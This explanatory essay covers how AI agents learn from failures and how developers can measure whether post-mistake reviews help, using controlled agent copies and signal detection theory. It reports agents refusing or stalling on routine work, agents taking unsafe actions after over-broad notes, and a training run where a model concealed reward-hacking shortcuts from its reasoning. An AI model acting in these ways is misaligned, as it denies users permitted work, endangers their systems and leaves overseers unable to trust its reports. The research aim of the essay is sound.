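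The researchers trace this excessive checking to training that rewards only the final result. Once the required test has passed, the model succeeds whether it submits the work or runs the test again, so the reward gives it no reason to submit right away. The researchers trained a small model on pairs of actions from such moments and reduced its rate of excessive checking from 70.3% to 58.9%. They also included cases where submitting would skip a required check, so that the model wouldn't simply learn to check less.

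Some repetition is useful, such as rerunning a test because its output was cut off or unclear. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes this from the wasteful reruns of agents that already have a clear result and are stuck.

Agents also ask about things they have already been told. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers for different kinds of users, the agents asked 609 questions. Of these, 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated, only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement.

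Needless refusals can depend on the software around the model. *ClawsBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 refused to continue in 39 runs after it saw the harmless warning "Authentication is disabled". The same model continued after seeing that warning in a different agent program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept deliberating and failed to act in 6.8% of its runs on routine tasks.

In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers put earlier refusals into a model's context and then gave it ordinary tasks. With 20 refusals in its context, Llama-3.1-8B refused 14.8% of these tasks, compared with none when there were no earlier refusals. Qwen3-30B-A3B's refusal rate barely changed, reaching 0.8%. The experiment tested the effect of past refusals, not past failures, but it suggests how one failure could lead to lasting caution. If an agent refuses a few tasks after an accident, having those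 refusals in its context could make it more likely to refuse others.

In the other experiment, the failure was the user's. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had Claude models talk to users who blamed a setback, such as a failed exam, on overly lenient feedback. The models wrote notes for future sessions and later reviewed 40 sound arguments. Without the notes, they wrongly found flaws in at most 4% of the arguments. With them, four of the five models did so in 46% to 65%. However, the users had also complained about being reassured instead of corrected, and most of the notes contained an explicit rule to judge the users' work strictly, so the models may have been responding to that demand and not to the failure.

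Other results bear less directly on the question. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *FeatureArc* that programming agents that extended their own code in stages rarely retested earlier stages. But nobody told the agents when a stage had failed, and in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, they never noticed the earlier error. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes agents that were falsely blamed for a problem and then damaged correct work. These agents overreacted to a supposed failure, but by doing too much rather than too little. Wu and colleagues' models answered "I don't know" more often after learning from self-belittling text, but that text didn't come from real mistakes.

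Remembering past cases doesn't have to make a system more cautious. *Membrane* (2026) describes a memory for a program that screens requests to an AI system. Adding the memory cut false refusals by more than 40% on two sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The program still blocked about 90% of harmful requests.

### The case for extra caution after serious harm

The rule for checks can also justify a lot of caution. If the lost data could never be recovered and was worth 60,000 minutes of work, a two-minute check would be worth doing even if the risk of losing the data were only about 0.003%. Checking before every deletion would then have been sensible even before the accident.

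Caution is also reasonable while nobody knows the cause, because the agent can't tell an ordinary accident from a new fault. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone has changed a setting in a way that now causes a loss in 5% of jobs. If nothing has changed, the risk is the 0.2% calculated earlier. The overall risk is then

0.20 × 5% + 0.80 × 0.2% ≈ 1.2%

This is well above the 0.33% threshold, so the agent should check every job for now. An unneeded check wastes two minutes, but the agent may be unable to undo a mistaken deletion.

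A developer who tries to correct overcaution with a lesson such as "stop asking" could cause a worse problem, because the agent may apply the lesson to high-stakes tasks. In another part of Liang and colleagues' study, users told agents not to ask for confirmation during minor chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agents usually recorded this in their notes as a standing rule. In later high-stakes simulations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions in 66% to 81% of runs with these notes, compared with less than 1% without them.

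### How extra caution can expire

Temporary caution needs a condition that ends it, such as someone finding the cause. The agent can then replace "check every job" with "check when the settings name more than one database", or stop checking if the company has fixed the problem.

If nobody finds the cause, the checks themselves can supply a reason to stop. Each time the agent finds that the right database is active, a new fault becomes a little less likely. After *n* such checks,

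P(fault) = 0.20 × 0.95ⁿ ÷ (0.20 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.80 × 0.998ⁿ)

After 45 checks without a problem, the chance of a fault is about 2.6% and the overall risk has fallen just below 0.33%. The agent can then stop checking every job. The 45 checks take 90 minutes, far less time than another loss would waste.

A rule can also have a review date, in case the job is too rare to produce 45 checks. On that date, the decision to renew the rule or drop it should be made by a person or in a new review. The database lesson might then read: "Until we know why the live database was active, print the database name before every deletion. Review this rule after 45 clean checks or on 1 March."

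Writing the limit into the lesson may not be enough. Liang and colleagues found that notes led Claude models to take unsafe actions in about 79% of runs even when a judge rated the notes as relatively narrow, compared with 86% for the broadest notes. Those notes gave permission instead of urging caution, but an agent might also apply a cautious note too broadly. It would be safer for a program to count the checks and remove the lesson when it expires. The program should also keep old refusals out of the agent's context, since they can encourage new ones.

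Counting works only if the cautious agent still does the job. For example, it can check before each deletion and learn whether the danger is still there. If it refuses all deletions instead, it learns nothing and could keep refusing indefinitely.

An agent that has dropped a tool has the same problem, so it should sometimes try the tool again where a failure would do little harm, such as in a test copy. Denrell and March warn that protections against giving up too early also make a learner more likely to persist with options that really are bad. Testing where failures do little harm limits the damage from this. The agent loses a few minutes if the tool is broken, and gets a reliable tool back if the first failure was bad luck.

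## Measuring whether the review helped

The failure avoidance rate counts only how often an agent avoids a known failure. An agent that deletes the wrong table and then refuses every later deletion would score 100%, the same as an agent that had learned to recognize the danger. To tell the two apart, a developer also has to test them on jobs where stopping would be a mistake.

The developer also has to account for improvement unrelated to the review. In *VRL-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that control computers, success rose from 36% on the first trial to 50% over later ones even when the agent never saw its reflections. If the agent had been reading them, a developer who only compared success before and after would have attributed that whole gain to the reflections.

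### Five versions of the same agent

Suppose the database agent has deleted the customers' table and written a review of the mistake. The developer makes copies of the agent with the same model, tools and instructions, and gives each copy a different text to read before its next job.

| Text given to the agent | Example | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| No review | None | How well the agent does anyway, including by luck or retrying |
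| Irrelevant note of equal length | The office's opening hours | The effect of having extra text in the context |
| The agent's own review | Whatever it wrote after the deletion | The effect of reviewing as it happens in practice |
| Review of another failure | An email sent to the wrong customer | The effect of reading about any failure |
| Verified diagnosis | "The agent connected without checking which database was active," confirmed by replays | The benefit of a correct review |

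If the agent's own review works no better than the review about the email, the agent has probably become more careful in general and learned little about databases. If the verified diagnosis works much better than the agent's own review, the agent's diagnosis is the weak point. To keep this comparison fair, the same model should write up the verified diagnosis in the same format and at the same length.

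Irrelevant text often doesn't help. *VibeMemBench* (2026) replaced the past experience normally given to three programming agents with a short passage about a woman who cooks dumplings and a cat asleep on a sofa. The agents' solve rates were 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points lower than with no memory, differences small enough to be chance. However, the passage was not the same length as the real experience. *MetaShare* (2026) matches the length more closely by shuffling real failure records so that each description of a change appears next to the result of a different change.

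Text from unrelated work can appear to help an agent. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), agents worked through a series of research tasks on energy systems with notes from earlier tasks in the series, notes from an unrelated series, or no notes. For Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.4, both kinds of notes led to similar final gains over no notes. Without the unrelated notes for comparison, the researchers could easily have concluded that the agents were applying what they had learned about energy systems.

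In *MC-EvoBench*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much like this one in the video game Minecraft. Their agents started with no experience, related experience, unrelated experience, or related experience in a shuffled order. The researchers reset the game world and the agent's inventory before each test so that tools left over from earlier couldn't improve its results. Related experience gave no reliable advantage. The one small gain, in crafting with different kinds of wood, depended on one of the five random seeds.

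### Hazards and safe look-alikes

Each copy of the agent then faces three kinds of job:

| Test | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated hazard | Rebuild a table in a project whose settings file names a test database and a live one | Check which is active |
| Related hazard | Empty a folder when two storage accounts contain folders of the same name | Check which account is open |
| Safe look-alike | Rebuild a table in a project whose settings file names only a test database | Go ahead |

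A case counts as hazardous if something the agent has read gives it good reason to stop, whether or not going ahead would have caused a loss. Labeling cases by their results would reward agents for good luck.

The look-alikes should resemble the hazards closely, or an agent could pass by reacting to the word "delete". Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, avoided this problem by asking models whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one, then asking the same about a dehumidifier. The tools and most of the words stay the same, so the model has to use the state of the room to answer correctly. For the database agent, the developer could keep the request and the command the same and change one line of the settings file.

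A "stop" here means the agent checks or asks before running the risky command, or declines to run it. The developer should record which of these the agent did, because a check might take seconds while a refusal leaves the job undone. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) point out in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* that standard evaluations often count a clarifying question as a refusal.

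Some agents will fail before they reach the decision being tested. In Song and colleagues' experiment, many agents got stuck collecting wood, so the researchers never saw how they would have handled later stages. If a database agent crashes while listing files, the run doesn't show whether it would have avoided the mistake. The developer should count that run separately or start the test from a saved state just before that decision.

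### Delay and intervening tasks

A review may help on the next job but not a month later. The developer can check for this by testing the agent on the hazards immediately after the review, after ten other tasks and after fifty. The agent may overlook the lesson among newer ones, and if the intervening tasks are all safe, it may also learn that checking is a waste of time.

A stored lesson stays the same while tools and settings change, so the developer should vary the delay separately from the number of tasks. *Experience Rot* (2026) reports that agents with outdated experience succeeded in 46% of tasks when the experience was their own. When the researchers wrote the history and included a step that checked the result, the agents copied the check and succeeded in 88%. A study that used only researcher-written histories would have found that outdated experience lowered the success rate by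 11 percentage points instead of 54. The experiment on reviews therefore needs reviews that the agent wrote itself.

The developer can copy the agent, so each test can start from a fresh copy, and nothing the agent learns in one test carries over to the next. The no-review version has to take the same tests after each delay, because its results can decline too, as they did in BenchTrace.

*VRL-Bench* also varied how often the agent saw its stored reflections after the same first failure. Reflections gave an early advantage that did not always last in later trials, and showing them every time did not always produce the highest success rate.

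### An example with signal detection theory

A single accuracy score can hide opposite errors. Dong and colleagues tested whether models could tell when to use a tool. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost the same accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but gemma-2-9b rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini used it most of the time, often when it shouldn't have.

Signal detection theory separates how well someone tells two kinds of case apart from how readily they respond. For an agent that should stop at hazards, it uses four quantities:

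- **The hit rate *H*** is the share of hazardous cases in which the agent stops.
- **The false alarm rate *F*** is the share of safe cases in which it stops.
- **Sensitivity**, written *d*′, measures how well the agent distinguishes hazardous cases from safe ones.
- **The criterion**, written *c*, measures how much evidence of danger the agent needs before it stops. A lower value means it stops more readily.

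The formulas are

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, and *z*(5%) is −1.645 because 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below its middle.

Suppose the agent stops in 40% of hazardous cases and 5% of safe ones before any review. Its sensitivity is −0.253 − (−1.645) ≈ 1.39. The table compares this baseline with the agent's results after two different reviews. The last two columns assume 1,000 jobs, 40 of them hazardous.

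| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity | Criterion | Stops in 40 hazardous jobs | Stops in 960 safe jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 40% | 5% | 1.39 | 0.95 | 16 | 48 |
| Review A | 80% | 6% | 2.40 | 0.36 | 32 | 58 |
| Review B | 80% | 35% | 1.23 | −0.23 | 32 | 336 |

Both reviews double the number of hazards that the agent catches, but it interrupts about ten more safe jobs after review A and 288 more after review B. If the original agent had simply become more cautious until it caught 80% of hazards, with its sensitivity unchanged, it would have interrupted about 29% of safe jobs. After review B, the agent interrupts slightly more than that, so it avoids more failures only by stopping more often and hasn't learned to recognize the danger. That may still be worthwhile if a loss is severe enough.

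Review B's pattern is a realistic risk because text in a model's context seems to change its caution more easily than its judgment. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models different standing instructions and measured when they refused harmful and harmless requests. The average criterion was 0.30 with instructions to refuse unsafe requests and 0.55 with instructions to answer directly, and all 13 models shifted in the same direction. The effects on sensitivity were smaller and varied between models. More explicit wording also made models refuse more without reliably helping them tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A very specific lesson could have the same effect, although the study didn't test lessons from a particular failure.

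### When the formulas mislead

The formulas assume that the agent's evidence of danger varies by the same amount in hazardous and safe cases. If so, as the agent becomes more cautious, *z*(*H*) and *z*(*F*) rise at the same rate, and plotting *z*(*H*) against *z*(*F*) gives a line with a slope of 1. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) reports slopes of 0.52 to 0.84 for models answering factual questions.

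With a slope of 0.7, an agent that only became more cautious would stop in about 47% of safe cases by the time it caught 80% of hazards, so review B's 35% would be a real but small improvement. It would be an improvement at any slope below about 0.87, which includes all the reported ones. Review A is an improvement at any plausible slope.

The developer can avoid relying on the assumption by also testing copies of the agent that get no review, only an instruction to be careful, worded more strongly for some copies than for others. Their results show how many false alarms the agent raises at each hit rate when it is only more cautious. The review has taught the agent something if the reviewed agent raises fewer false alarms than these copies at the same hit rate.

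Small differences in sensitivity are also weak evidence of a real change. *Represented but misread* (2026) changed only how inclined models were to give a certain answer, which in theory should not affect sensitivity. Measured sensitivity still shifted by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. The drop from 1.39 to 1.23 after review B is about that size.

If an agent stops in every hazardous case or in no safe one, *z* is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of stops and 1 to the number of cases. An agent that stops at 20 out of 20 hazards then has a hit rate of 20.5/21, or about 98%.

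### Three measures of self-blame

A review can improve the agent's work and still contain false self-blame, so the developer has to measure self-blame separately.

**Attribution error in both directions.** Measuring this requires failures with a known cause. The developer can identify them as Li and colleagues did for ReTAS, by checking whether the agent had all the information it needed. One error rate is the share of failures from outside causes for which the agent blames itself. The other is the share of its own mistakes that it blames on something else. If one agent wrongly blames itself for 30 of 100 outside failures and wrongly excuses 5 of 100 of its own mistakes, and another agent has those rates reversed, both are right 82.5% of the time, so the developer needs the separate rates to see that they have opposite problems.

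The prompt should let the agent name more than one cause, since many failures have several. It should also put the agent in different roles. When Li and colleagues asked GLM-4.6 to explain failures on finance questions, first as the agent that did the work and then as a critic, its attribution changed in 52.7% of cases.

**General self-condemnation** is the share of reviews that contain a sweeping negative claim about the agent, such as "I can't be trusted with databases." A specific admission, such as "I skipped the check", doesn't count. Reviews of successful attempts and of failures the agent didn't cause provide a baseline, because a model may write this way whatever happened.

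**Later abstention.** The developer collects questions that the agent has answered correctly several times, then asks them again after the agent has read either its own review or an irrelevant note of equal length. Suppose it replies "I don't know" to 4 of 200 questions after the note and 18 of 200 after the review. The review has then raised its abstention rate on questions it can answer by 7 percentage points. The test should also include unanswerable questions, because abstaining more often on those is an improvement.

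This measure could show whether one harsh review has the effect that Wu and colleagues found after training on self-belittling text.

Tone alone is weak evidence of self-blame. An agent can write "I'm terribly sorry, this was all my fault" and then do the next job well, or write a calm report and then start refusing ordinary work. To test how much the user's tone affects the agent's, the developer could show copies of the agent the same failure, some with an angry message and others with a neutral one. If the angry message leads to longer apologies but doesn't change what the agent says caused the failure or how it works afterward, the longer apologies are more a response to the message than a sign of how the agent views its mistake.

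### What happens when training scores the text

If a developer finds too much self-blame, penalizing it in training could backfire, and so could rewarding reviews that sound honest and composed. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that suggests why. A penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended) also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning. The model mentioned shortcuts much less, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

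*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes more detail from the company's safety report. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with shortcuts increased by 26%. In a comparable run where the scorer no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The affected run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model.

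Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, the model would have mentioned 89 in its reasoning and left out 11. By the end there would have been 126, with 80 mentioned and 46 left out. Anyone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a fall of about 10% and concluded that training was working.

Scoring the text of reviews could have a similar effect. If the database agent loses points for writing "I skipped the check", it may learn to leave that sentence out and go on skipping checks, and the company would lose the most useful line in the review. Rewarding contrition may instead teach the agent to confess to things it didn't do. Google's case concerned reasoning written during a task, so the effect on reviews written afterwards could be weaker, but in both cases the model can raise its score by changing only the words.

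It is safer to measure the review's text without training on it, and to reward how the agent later handles both hazards and safe situations that resemble them. Rewarding the agent for correctly identifying the cause of a failure, as Li and colleagues did with ReTAS, is also more defensible than rewarding a tone, because the score depends on whether the explanation is right. This works only for failures with a known cause, and developers should keep some of those failures out of training to test whether the model can find causes or has only learned the expected answers.

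### Training models to report their own faults

Researchers have had some success training models to admit faults directly. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In each one, the model answered a question and the user asked whether the answer was true. The model admitted the answer was false in half the conversations and stood by a true answer in the rest. The true answers matter because a model trained only on admissions could learn to confess every time.

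They then gave the model longer tasks with a secret second goal and orders not to reveal it. In one, it had to book flights for conference visitors while secretly choosing only American Airlines, even though this was far more expensive. The original model never admitted to a hidden goal, while the trained model almost always did, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases where it had none.

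After the training, the model admitted its hidden goals but completed them about as often as before. The admissions also concerned what the model had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded, so they are weaker evidence that a model can describe its own mistakes accurately. The model was less forthcoming when asked about harm. An agent trained this way might answer honestly in a review, but it would still need a lesson that changes what it does next time.

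This method trains the same weights the model uses for its ordinary work and deliberately teaches the model some false answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids changing the working model by training an honest persona in a small set of added weights, which developers switch off while the model works. Scoring the persona's reports then can't alter how the model does its job, but it could still affect how honest the reports are, so the developer would have to check them against known faults.

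### Noise, task order and unreliable judges

Even a well-designed experiment can mislead if it is too small, because agents' results vary a lot between identical runs. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two memory systems, including ReasoningBank, on web-browsing tasks with GPT-5 mini, running each experiment three times. On one set of 180 tasks, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 percentage points without memory and by 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Overall, memory increased the variation in 17 of 24 comparisons. Early luck can affect the first lessons, which then affect everything that follows.

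On one large set of tasks, ReasoningBank improved the average success rate by 1.5 points. With only three runs, a difference at least that large would occur about 23% of the time by chance alone. The standard task order also began with easier tasks, and when the researchers shuffled it, the 1.5-point gain became a 4.5-point loss. Users don't send their requests in order of difficulty, so the experiment on reviews should use several random orders and give every version of the agent the same ones.

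Unclear information caused some of the drop. For example, the system wrote lessons recommending APIs to an agent that could use only a web browser. More detailed feedback and clearer descriptions of the environment reversed 31% of the drop.

Ye and colleagues gave the memory systems the true result of each task because they had found a model's verdicts too noisy. For the database experiment, an ordinary program can read from the record whether the agent stopped. Judging whether a review condemns the agent in general takes a person or a model, and the judge's mistakes can distort the result badly when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of self-condemning reviews but also flags 10% of the others, and it flags 14% of all reviews. The true share is

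(0.14 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 5%

so about two thirds of the flagged reviews are false alarms. To make this correction, the developer needs people to label a sample of reviews and show how often the judge is wrong.

The judge also shouldn't know which version of the agent it is reading, because that could bias its judgment toward the expected result. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's study, the judge was a small model that received only the response, not the instructions behind it. It judged each response three times under differently worded rules, and unclear cases went to a panel of other judges.

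Smaller effects take more runs to detect. With 100 hazardous and 100 safe cases for each version of the agent, the 95% interval for review A's gain in sensitivity of 1.00 is about 0.32 to 1.69. With 20 of each, it is about −0.52 to 2.53, so the developer couldn't rule out that the review had no effect. For review B, even 100 of each would leave the direction of the change uncertain.

These intervals assume that the runs are independent, which they aren't if many of them use the same review. If each review is used in *m* of *n* runs and the results from one review have a correlation of ρ, the experiment is worth only about

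*n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

independent runs. With a correlation of 0.3, 100 runs based on 5 reviews are worth about 15 independent ones, but 100 runs based on 50 reviews are worth about 77. It is therefore better to collect many different failures, each with its own review, than to test one review again and again.

Testing five texts with three kinds of job and three numbers of intervening tasks requires 45 combinations. At 100 runs each, that makes 4,500 test runs, plus the intervening tasks. Tests of single decisions are much cheaper. Nakayashiki's experiment on lessons from luck made more than 120,000 requests to models and cost $543. A developer could use a test like that to discard the least promising kinds of review, then do full runs on the few that remain.
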